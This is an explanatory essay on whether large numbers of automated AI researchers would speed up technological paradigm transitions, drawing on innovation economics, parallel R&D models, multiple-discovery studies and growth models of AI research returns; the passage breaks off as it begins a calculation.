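# Whether abundant automated researchers would shorten paradigm transitions

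## Paradigms, transitions and automated researchers

A paradigm transition is the replacement of one basic way of solving a technical problem by another. For example, solid-state components replaced thermionic valves in electronics, and flat liquid-crystal panels replaced the glass picture tube in computer screens. Research takes up only part of such a transition. People have to find the new approach, but they also have to prove that it works, equip factories for it and persuade users to switch.

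In the 2020s AI systems began to do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. An automated researcher is an AI system that does research work a skilled person would otherwise do, and its owner can run many copies at once. With enough copies, a laboratory could pursue many rival approaches at the same time (parallel search) and might find the successor to the prevailing approach (the incumbent) much earlier than people would without them. Finding the successor earlier would not necessarily shorten the whole transition.

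### Technological paradigms

The word paradigm comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1962 described how a scientific community works for long periods within a shared framework, solving the puzzles that belong to it, until a different framework displaces it. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to industry. He argued that technical progress comes from the interaction of demand and new science. Economists at the time attributed it either to demand, with firms choosing among existing techniques, or to new science, with little regard to economic activity.

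A technological paradigm is a shared basic approach to a technical problem, within which most improvements are refinements. Engineers who share one agree on which problems matter, which methods are worth trying and what counts as an improvement. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, add that part of this knowledge is tacit, held in people's skills and firms' habits rather than in blueprints. A firm that changes paradigm therefore gives up some of these skills and habits as well as its designs. Economists in this tradition apply the term to fairly narrow technologies, such as semiconductors or the internal combustion engine, and use other terms for economy-wide changes such as electrification.

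Dosi and Nelson, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, call progress inside a paradigm "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical innovation" for advances that go with a change of paradigm. Their example is the thermionic valve, whose designers worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. Solid-state components made heat loss matter less and miniaturization matter far more. This change in criteria makes an early successor hard to judge, because it can look like a failure by the old ones.

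AI researchers disagree about where one paradigm ends. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the current paradigm as training large transformers (the neural-network design behind today's language models) on huge amounts of human-made data, followed by rounds of tuning, after which the parameters stay fixed. They count additions such as longer memory or learning on the job as evolutions of that paradigm. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their examples of "novel paradigms in AI" are models that learned through trial and reward to reason at length before answering, a technique that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues place inside the current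 paradigm.

Any claim about the speed of paradigm transitions depends on which usage is chosen. AI has gone through a quick paradigm transition within the last few years under the generous usage, but under the DeepMind usage it is still in the paradigm of pretrained transformers, and researchers have no recent completed transition from which to estimate how long leaving it would take.

### The S-curve

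Performance within one paradigm often follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while the basic problems remain open, speeds up once a workable design exists and firms focus on refining it, and slows again as the approach nears its limits. The usual picture of long-run progress is a series of these curves, in which each new paradigm starts out performing worse than the old one, improves faster, and overtakes it.

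The reason the old curve flattens is less settled than the picture suggests. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) collects several explanations from earlier work, including limits of scale, the growing complexity of the system, and engineers running out of useful new combinations of parts. A technology may also stop improving because people abandon it. To the extent that this last explanation holds, the curve is flat because researchers left, and a large new supply of them could make the old approach improve again.

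Computer screens are one example. Sood and colleagues date the cathode-ray tube, the technology in old, deep monitors, to 1929 and the liquid-crystal display to 1967. Liquid crystal first overtook the tube in performance in 1996, after 29 years. The tube regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001, 34 years after the liquid-crystal display appeared. Sony, the market leader, kept investing in tubes after 1996, and by 2006 it needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal monitors.

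A technology's performance does not always follow a smooth S-curve. When Sood and colleagues forecast the most recent five years of 25 technologies, a model of irregular jumps separated by waits had a lower median error than any of the S-shaped curves they tried. Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then jumped back into the lead after almost 20 years.

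### The four stages of a transition

A transition has four stages. Search means finding candidate successors, and testing means learning which of them work. Tooling means making the equipment and complementary parts that the successor needs, such as a new kind of lithography machine for a new generation of chips. Build-up means investing in production and switching users from the incumbent.

These stages often overlap because, as Dosi and Nelson explain, inventors always reach beyond what anyone fully understands and eventually have to learn from actual use what works and what works better. They also treat enlarging a process from the laboratory to the factory as a learning task. A firm that builds its first plant is therefore still testing, and a failure there can send its engineers back to search. With screens, the overlap lasted decades, as manufacturers sold and improved liquid-crystal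 products long before these could beat the cathode-ray tube.

How much each stage matters varies by field. A new way of training an AI model needs no new factory. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Genewein and colleagues add that even researchers who exist only as software, and think faster than people, must run experiments and wait for the outcomes. This limit applies to both fields, though less to digital work.

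### Adding up the stages

If the stages follow one another without overlap, the length of a transition is a sum:

total time = t1/s1 + t2/s2 + t3/s3 + t4/s4

Here each t is the length of a stage at the ordinary pace, and each s is how many times faster the stage goes with the extra researchers. A stage they cannot speed up has s = 1. The two examples below use invented numbers to show the arithmetic. In both, search becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes.

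| Stage (years, invented) | Hardware, ordinary pace | Hardware, faster search | Software, ordinary pace | Software, faster search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tooling | 7 | 7 | none | none |
| Build-up | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 20 | 14.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Tenfold faster search makes the hardware transition about 1.4 times as fast and the software transition about twice as fast. The hardware transition saves more years, 5.4 against 1.8, because its search takes longer to begin with. Neither can gain much more, since even if search took no time, the hardware transition would still last 14 years and the software transition a year and a half. Going from ten times faster search to a thousand times faster would save the hardware firm about seven months.

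Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on the share of the time that part took to begin with. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI laboratories in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Once a company has automated most of its research process, the automated steps have to wait for the ones people still do, and each further step it automates brings a larger speed-up than the one before. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. Likewise, in the invented hardware case, making testing ten times faster saves 3.6 years whether or not search has already sped up, but that is 18% of the original 20 years and 25% of the 14.6 years that remain after search has sped up.

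If the hardware firm starts tooling two years before testing ends, both hardware totals drop by two years and the saving from faster search stays at 5.4 years. The terms also affect each other, which is harder to account for. A search that turns up ten times as many candidates leaves more to test. If testing took twice as long as a result, the hardware transition would last 18.6 years and most of the saving would be lost. But a wider search might also find a successor that existing factories can make, which would take years off tooling without anyone working faster on the tools.

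### How many researchers count as abundant

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run by dividing the tokens it could generate in a day by the tokens one researcher-day takes. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives a rough figure for one researcher-day. The result is 20 million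 researchers. To allow for error, they vary the tokens per researcher-day tenfold in each direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

That division assumes that the developer uses all its capacity for running models on researchers and leaves nothing for customers. Dropping this assumption would still leave a large workforce, since one percent of the capacity would supply 200,000 researchers. The condition about running costs is less certain. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, which would increase the number of researchers, but they also warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power. The division also leaves out talent, and Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Trying out ideas also takes computing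 power (experimental compute), in addition to what is needed to run the researchers.

Some evidence suggests that scarce resources have held back rival technologies. Sood and colleagues found that when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. This fits their hypothesis that rivals divide a roughly fixed pool of money, researchers and laboratories, but their data don't include research spending, which would be needed to test it directly. Automated researchers would enlarge one part of that pool, the supply of researchers.

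### How much research AI does in late 2026

AI systems now do much of the daily work of AI research, and people still direct it. Pistillo and colleagues compile the newest figures. As of November 2026, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. In January 2025, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of it, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic also rates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning roughly that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of work by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for every workday of a human researcher.

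Each of these numbers comes from the company it describes, and the companies count differently. Workdays of agent effort measure how long agents run, which may be a poor guide to what they find out. Outside estimates are narrower in scope. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, judged that internal AI systems were likely helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to a report cited by Pistillo and colleagues. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI's help with AI research already feeds on itself, so that progress would accelerate with no further growth in staff or computing power. That depends on how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, which is closely tied to the returns to research effort (r). They estimate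 that each point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on reported gains among engineers, and they think the effect is growing.

People still set the higher-level direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over some of these tasks soon, and they cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. That role matters most for paradigm transitions, because leaving a paradigm is a decision about direction. A company could automate nearly all of its coding while its staff kept choosing to refine their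 existing approach.

### Finding a successor and completing a transition

Finding a successor sooner does not guarantee that the transition finishes sooner. In the invented hardware case, the successor is ready for testing after 0.6 years instead of 6, but this shortens the transition by 5.4 years only if the later stages can also start earlier. If the firm's equipment suppliers have no free capacity until the tenth year, when tooling would have begun anyway, the successor waits 5.4 years and the transition still takes 20 years. The liquid-crystal display took 34 years to prevail after it first appeared, although the dates alone are not enough to tell how much of that time more researchers could have saved.

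The stage sum measures how long a transition takes from the first day of search, but not when that search begins. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts in AI to come mostly in response to hitting the ceiling of the current paradigm. A laboratory with researchers to spare could look for a successor earlier, while the current paradigm is still improving quickly. Its transition might then end at an earlier date even if it took as long as before, or longer.

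The question has two parts. How much would abundant automated researchers speed up each of the four stages? And how much of the time they save in search would still be saved once the successor has replaced the incumbent in use, after any waiting in the later stages?

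## Searching many rival approaches at once

A laboratory that does not know which of several approaches will work can try them one after another or all at once. Trying them all at once usually costs more, because the laboratory also pays for approaches it later drops, but it gives an answer sooner. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied when the earlier answer is worth the extra cost. The argument that abundant automated researchers would find successor paradigms early is largely RAND's argument applied to many more searchers.

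### When parallel development pays

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that the Air Force should develop rival designs side by side when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which of several alternatives is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Nelson also assumed that early work can remove much of the uncertainty. A firm looking for a successor to its paradigm meets the first two conditions almost by definition, but whether its early tests are cheap and informative depends on the field.

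*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) sets out and extends an example that Nelson worked through in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and flying it shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at once, finishes a good one if it has one, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

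All n designs turn out poor with probability 0.6^n, so the expected cost (in millions of dollars) and time (in months) are:

cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n

time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
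| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Each prototype after the second saves time but adds cost. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month earlier, and on that assumption three is the best number.

If automated researchers cut the price of a prototype to $1 million, the same formulas would make seven the best number of designs to try, and the expected time would fall from 46.5 months to 40.8. It could never fall below 40 months, however many designs the Air Force tried, because finishing the aircraft is a serial step, meaning work that cannot start until an earlier step has ended. The prototype has to be built first, however many researchers there are.

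Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel plans only with a plan that builds a single prototype and must accept it. The Air Force could also build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and build another. With up to three such tries, the expected cost is $80.4 million and the expected time is 65.7 months. Building all three prototypes at the same time costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months. Scherer concludes that the choice depends on how much benefit each month of earlier use brings, with larger benefits justifying more parallel approaches.

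### The chance that at least one approach works

Suppose that each approach has a probability p of working. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the approaches are independent, so that the failure of one leaves the odds of the others unchanged, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each approach independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten approaches and 99.4% with a hundred. The tenth approach adds about 3 percentage points and the hundredth about 0.03, so a laboratory that already runs a hundred such approaches gains almost nothing by running a thousand.

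Ordinary industrial research has much better odds than this. Lach and Sauer (2001) report in *R&D, Subsidies and Productivity* that average rates of technical success were between 52% and 68% in a sample of projects that Mansfield and colleagues studied. If each approach has a 60% chance, three approaches have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, so a firm has little need for huge numbers of researchers. Large numbers matter when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a successor needs two things to go right together, each with a 5% chance, then each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success and ten attempts have a 2.5% chance. Reaching 40% takes about 200 attempts, and a thousand attempts reach 92%. A company with a few dozen human teams could not search on that scale, but a company with millions of automated researchers might, if trying an approach needed little besides their labor.

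When each of n approaches has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to n times p, so doubling the number of approaches helps about as much as doubling the odds of each one. A hundred times as many researchers with ideas a hundredth as promising would therefore be no more likely to succeed. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that brute-force search fails in chess and nearly every other realistic problem, even with a great deal of computing power, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly. In research, this means choosing better candidates, which is part of research taste, the skill of picking problems and experiments worth doing.

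The most important assumption here is that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one premise, such as the existence of a suitable material, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 10% chance of working, so its overall chance is still 5%. But the chance that at least one works falls from 40% to 33% for ten approaches and from 99.4% to 50% for a hundred, and adding more cannot raise it above 50%. Copies of a single AI model could share blind spots, which would limit their search in the same way.

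### The wait for the first success

The chance formula leaves out time. Suppose each team has a constant chance of success in every short period, at an average rate of λ successes a year. A team working alone then waits 1/λ years on average. The probability that it has still found nothing after t years is e^(−λt), so the probability that none of n independent teams has found anything is e^(−nλt). This is the same curve with a rate n times as high, which means:

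average wait for the first success = 1/(nλ)

If one team would need 20 years, ten teams need two years and a hundred need about ten weeks. This is the most favorable result for parallel search, and it needs the strongest assumptions. The formula lets a team succeed on its first day, so a thousand teams would need only a week, which is absurd for almost any real problem. If every approach needs at least a year of work before it can succeed, the waits for one, ten, a hundred and a thousand teams become 21 years, 3 years, 1.2 years and just over 1 year. This minimum working time has the same effect as the 40 months in Nelson's example. Automated researchers could shorten it by working faster, but adding more of them would not.

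Assuming a constant rate also means assuming that teams learn nothing from one another. Scherer points out that learning can favor either plan. It is better to wait for an attempt's result before starting others if a failure would show where to look next, and better to run teams together if they can borrow from each other while they work.

Scherer also calculated how a firm should spread its attempts over time when each has a 1% chance of success. An attempt takes a year and costs $1,000, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. A firm that must make all its attempts in the first year does best with 108 of them, and it fails about a third of the time. A firm that can use two years plans up to 174 attempts, half in each year, and skips the second half if the first produces a success. It succeeds 83% of the time, after 1.42 years on average, and makes substantially more profit.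 Spreading the attempts over three or four years adds little more.

Searching in two or three waves delays this firm by a few months. The delay depends on how long each attempt takes, so it would be only days for a laboratory whose attempts took a week. That laboratory could learn from each wave before starting the next and still finish early. Very fast researchers would therefore do best with many quick waves, and the number working at once would matter less.

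### The value of the best result

So far this section has treated each approach as either working or failing. Successes also differ in quality, so a firm that runs several approaches can keep the best. How much it gains from running more depends on the shape of the distribution of results.

Suppose the approaches' results follow a bell curve with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds fall between 85 and 115. On average, the best of ten approaches scores 123, the best of a hundred scores 138 and the best of a thousand scores 149. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. When the number of approaches, n, is large, the best result exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which grows very slowly.

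Payoffs from inventions do not follow a bell curve. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounts for between 48% and 93% of all the profits in the samples economists have examined. To imitate this, he made each payoff equal to $1,000 multiplied by ten to the power of a number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. About one approach in six then pays more than $10,000, and one in 44 pays more than $100,000. The results for this distribution and for the other formulas are:

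| Approaches | At least one works (p = 5%) | Average wait, no minimum time | Best score, bell curve | Typical best payoff, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 years | 100 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 2 years | 123 | $35,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10 weeks | 138 | $320,000 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1 week | 149 | $1.7 million |

With skewed payoffs, going from a hundred approaches to a thousand raises the typical best payoff more than fivefold. If paradigms resemble Scherer's inventions, with a few possible successors far better than the rest, a wide search remains useful long after it has found one that works. It might also find a successor good enough to justify the cost of new factories, even if an ordinary one would not.

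Scherer used this distribution in what he calls a dartboard experiment. Each board has 100 cells, and each cell holds a payoff. A firm throws darts at random, pays a fixed cost per throw, and collects the payoff of each cell it hits, but only once. Scherer averaged the results over 40 boards. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, firms did best with at least 100 throws, the largest number he tried. At $6,000 a throw the best number was 50, with an average net payoff of about $150,000, and at $8,000 it was 20. Firms should therefore search more widely when trials are cheaper, and one would expect the same if automated researchers lowered the cost of trying an approach. The exact numbers are less reliable because average payoffs depended heavily on a few lucky hits. The largest payoff on a board ranged from about $58,000 to more than $1 million.

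Random search also wastes many trials in this experiment. With 100 throws at 100 cells, about 36 throws hit a cell that the firm had already hit. Scherer warns that the waste would be greater if one organization ran all the trials and favored certain broad technical approaches, because its darts would land close together. A firm that can tell its teams apart can avoid repeats by assigning each team to a different cell.

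Even so, a firm should not search without limit. In Lach and Sauer's model, a firm sets up n teams, each proposes one solution to the same problem, and the firm develops the most profitable proposal. The gain from each added team shrinks toward zero, so the best number of teams is finite as long as each team costs something. Extra teams raise the chance that the firm finds a proposal worth developing, but not the chance that the chosen proposal works, which is a matter for testing and the later stages.

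### Five routes to an atomic bomb

Scherer collects cases in which firms and governments tried many possibilities, though he notes that nobody has systematic evidence on how common this is. According to tradition, Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for his electric lamp filament. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 different polyamides while looking for the fiber that became nylon, and carried five into further experiments. Most of these trials compared variants within one approach, with Edison's materials all intended for an incandescent lamp and DuPont's compounds all polyamides.

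The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is closer to a search among rival paradigms. A bomb needed either a rare form of uranium, which is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which nuclear reactors produce. US defense authorities backed five methods of producing these materials. In May 1942 they expected each method to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production.

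Opinions about the five methods changed repeatedly. In December 1941, according to Scherer, the most promising seemed to be gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and the centrifuge, which spins it. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion succeeded, and together with electromagnetic separation it supplied the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later used plutonium. The project also developed two bomb designs side by side, a gun-type weapon for uranium and an implosion device for plutonium.

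If the planners had funded only their two favorites of December 1941, they would have spent half the money on a method that failed, and the other favorite would have lacked the method it was combined with in practice. That supports parallel search. But the formulas treat the approaches as rivals and count only the first success. Here two approaches worked as parts of one process, so the formulas understate what parallel search contributed.

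The Manhattan Project broke one of Nelson's conditions by paying for several routes through full-scale production, whereas he recommended parallel work in the early, cheap stages. This could still be sensible under Scherer's rule about benefits, because the government thought that getting the bomb early was worth almost any price. Few companies looking for a successor could afford to treat it that way. Even with parallel routes, enormous funds and wartime urgency, the project took 39 months from the May 1942 estimates to Hiroshima.

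The planners were right that the centrifuge could not be ready in time, but the approach was sound, and it later became the preferred method of low-income countries that wanted enriched uranium. A laboratory that runs hundreds of approaches on a short schedule will likewise discard some that only needed more time, so its list of failures is poor evidence about which approaches can never work.

### The argument applied to AI research

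Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, apply a version of this reasoning to AI. They work at FAIR, a research laboratory of the technology company Meta, and they want AI systems designed to do research together with people. They list four past "paradigm shifts" in the field, each of which paired a new method with a new kind of data:

- the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures and AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it
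- text collected from the web and large transformers
- examples of people's instructions and training on human feedback
- reasoning problems with checkable answers and training that rewards correct ones

They say that in each case the researchers found the combination only after a great deal of effort and many smaller results and dead ends. They infer that anything that makes people better at research would speed up this process, and that strong AI collaborators should therefore bring the next shifts sooner.

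These examples are separate paradigms only in the broad sense of the word, since Genewein and colleagues would count the last three as one. The pairing of methods and data is still useful evidence about the size of the search. When a method works only with a certain kind of data, researchers who vary only the method or only the dataset can miss the right combination. The odds for each attempt are then closer to the 0.25% in the earlier example than to the 5%, so having many researchers would matter more.

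Weston and Foerster, however, expect faster progress mainly from combining the complementary skills of people and AI systems. They contrast their goal of better research with systems that fully automate the production of papers. In terms of the formula, they want to raise p more than n. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing mixed teams with people alone or AI systems alone, so it does not test the claim that collaboration is the fastest route.

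Genewein and colleagues rely more on quantity to answer the well-known worry that research gets harder over time. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity per person tends to decline as a field matures. Sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new idea will take more effort than the last.

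Genewein and colleagues answer that an eighteenfold increase in researchers is easy with software, though hard with people, who take years to train. A company with artificial researchers as capable as human ones could run about twenty times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. They also estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many researchers at the same cost after a little more than a year, though they note that part of the growth comes from spending more on hardware, so it would take somewhat longer. They think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress, and they conclude that the growing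 difficulty of research is "perhaps only a minor friction".

In the formula, harder research means a lower p. If p falls to an eighteenth of its old value, 18 times as many independent attempts restore the old odds, at least while p is small. The reply is convincing for the cognitive part of research, and Genewein and colleagues limit it to that part. Adding a researcher costs much more if it also means running another large experiment.

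The eighteenfold figure describes the task of keeping transistor counts on a steady curve, not the effort needed to find a successor. Finding one might take less effort, if few people have looked outside the incumbent and easy discoveries remain there, or far more, if nobody knows where to start. Genewein and colleagues call true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, so they have no estimate of p to combine with their millions of researchers.

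### Multiple invention

The case for parallel search depends on extra searchers finding things that others would have missed or found much later. The history of invention gives some reason to doubt that they would. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The technology writer Kelly (2010) quotes some of their cases, which date from 1420 to 1901. Five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to railroads independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railroad was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

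The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a considerable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier he had made a stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need a special explanation.

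The formula for waiting times partly supports this objection. If n teams each succeed at the same constant rate λ, the first success comes after 1/(nλ) years on average, and the second team succeeds an average of 1/((n − 1)λ) years later, which is nearly the same interval when there are many teams. So when several people make the same discovery within a year or two of each other, it probably became possible only a year or two before the first of them made it. A thousand more searchers could have saved at most that year or two. Nearly all the delay came earlier, before prerequisites such as the electric motor or the railroad existed, and extra searchers would shorten it only if they could also produce those prerequisites sooner.

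Rivals may also duplicate each other's work for economic reasons. Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many problems, and many possible ways of attacking them, are public knowledge. Several AI companies with huge numbers of researchers could therefore send them all after the same ideas. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that someone succeeds, but competing firms can do too much of it.

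Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it includes only cases of multiple discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that start from all the work in a field and count the overlaps. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are anticipated before they are finished. Hill and Stein found that between 1999 and 2017 independent teams had worked on the same discovery for 2.9% of protein structures. The rate among US patents was far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02% of the patents applied for in a comparable period.

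Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54% to 67%. On that estimate, nobody else would publish most ordinary ideas for at least 20 years. At 2.5% a year, the chance that someone finds the idea within 20 years is about 40%. Ten times as much independent search would raise it to 99.4%.

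Periods when politics separated scientists partly support this estimate. During the First World War, the share of citations to papers from the opposing side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. After the Soviet Union opened up, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that scientists there had worked extensively on the kind of problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. If discoveries arrived as soon as their prerequisites existed, the two communities should have found much the same things.

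The low rates probably understate how often an idea would be found twice. Scientists and inventors get most of the credit, or the patent, only if they are first, so they avoid what others are already working on. Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and uncommon for the rest. Successors to a paradigm are very important, but people often do not recognize them in advance. If everyone expects a successor and many laboratories are already pursuing it, extra researchers would mostly reach the same result slightly earlier. They could bring the discovery forward by many years if the successor looks unpromising, because Merton's condition about attention is then not met.

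All of this evidence leaves out ideas that nobody has found, which are the ones a larger search would look for. The lists contain only ideas that at least two people found, and the rates compare those with ideas that at least one person found. Late discoveries give indirect evidence about such ideas. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the scientific and technological ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, suspects that waits this long are common. More researchers could remove a delay like this if someone set a few of them to work on a combination that almost nobody else thought worth trying.

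## Limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and floor space can at least double its output by running a second copy of everything it already does. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

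The formula for the wait until a first success leaves out these difficulties. It implies that a hundred teams succeed a hundred times as fast as one, and that adding another team always shortens the wait.

### Duplication, serial steps and coordination

Researchers duplicate each other's work when they cannot see what others have done or plan to do. According to *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, groups that fail to foresee which AI tools will appear regardless of their own work risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs many automated research projects at once. They call a similar danger the "101st-paper trap", in which a person or an AI agent reads the first hundred papers in a field and then tends to propose an idea that the 101st already contains.

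Steps that must happen in sequence limit how much adding researchers can speed up research, even if no one duplicates anyone else's work, as Amdahl's law implies. AI experiments have such steps because each stage of a computation depends on the result of the previous one. Trammell notes that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment.

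A laboratory also cannot avoid serial work by trying every possibility at once. Trammell supposes that a model has 10 trillion parameters and that each can take only two values, which gives 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

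Coordination takes more effort as a team grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a 1975 rule about software projects, which says that the effort spent on communication grows with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. If each researcher spent 1% of the working day keeping up with each colleague (an invented figure), a team of 50 would get as much done as about 25 people who never had to talk. In a team of 100, each person would have 1% of the day left, and the whole team would do the work of one person. Real organizations avoid this by splitting into groups that rarely need to talk to each other, which works only if someone can divide the problem that way.

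### The standard growth model and r

Forecasts of what automated researchers would do usually start from a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It covers duplication and coordination with a single number. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles at λ = 1 and rises by about 41% at λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

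The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. At r = 1.5, each doubling of cumulative effort yields one and a half doublings of software quality. After full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applied this model to AI research and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

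Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals for two of the subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The interval for the third is 1.07 to 3.21.

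Chan and colleagues then work out how fast progress would accelerate:

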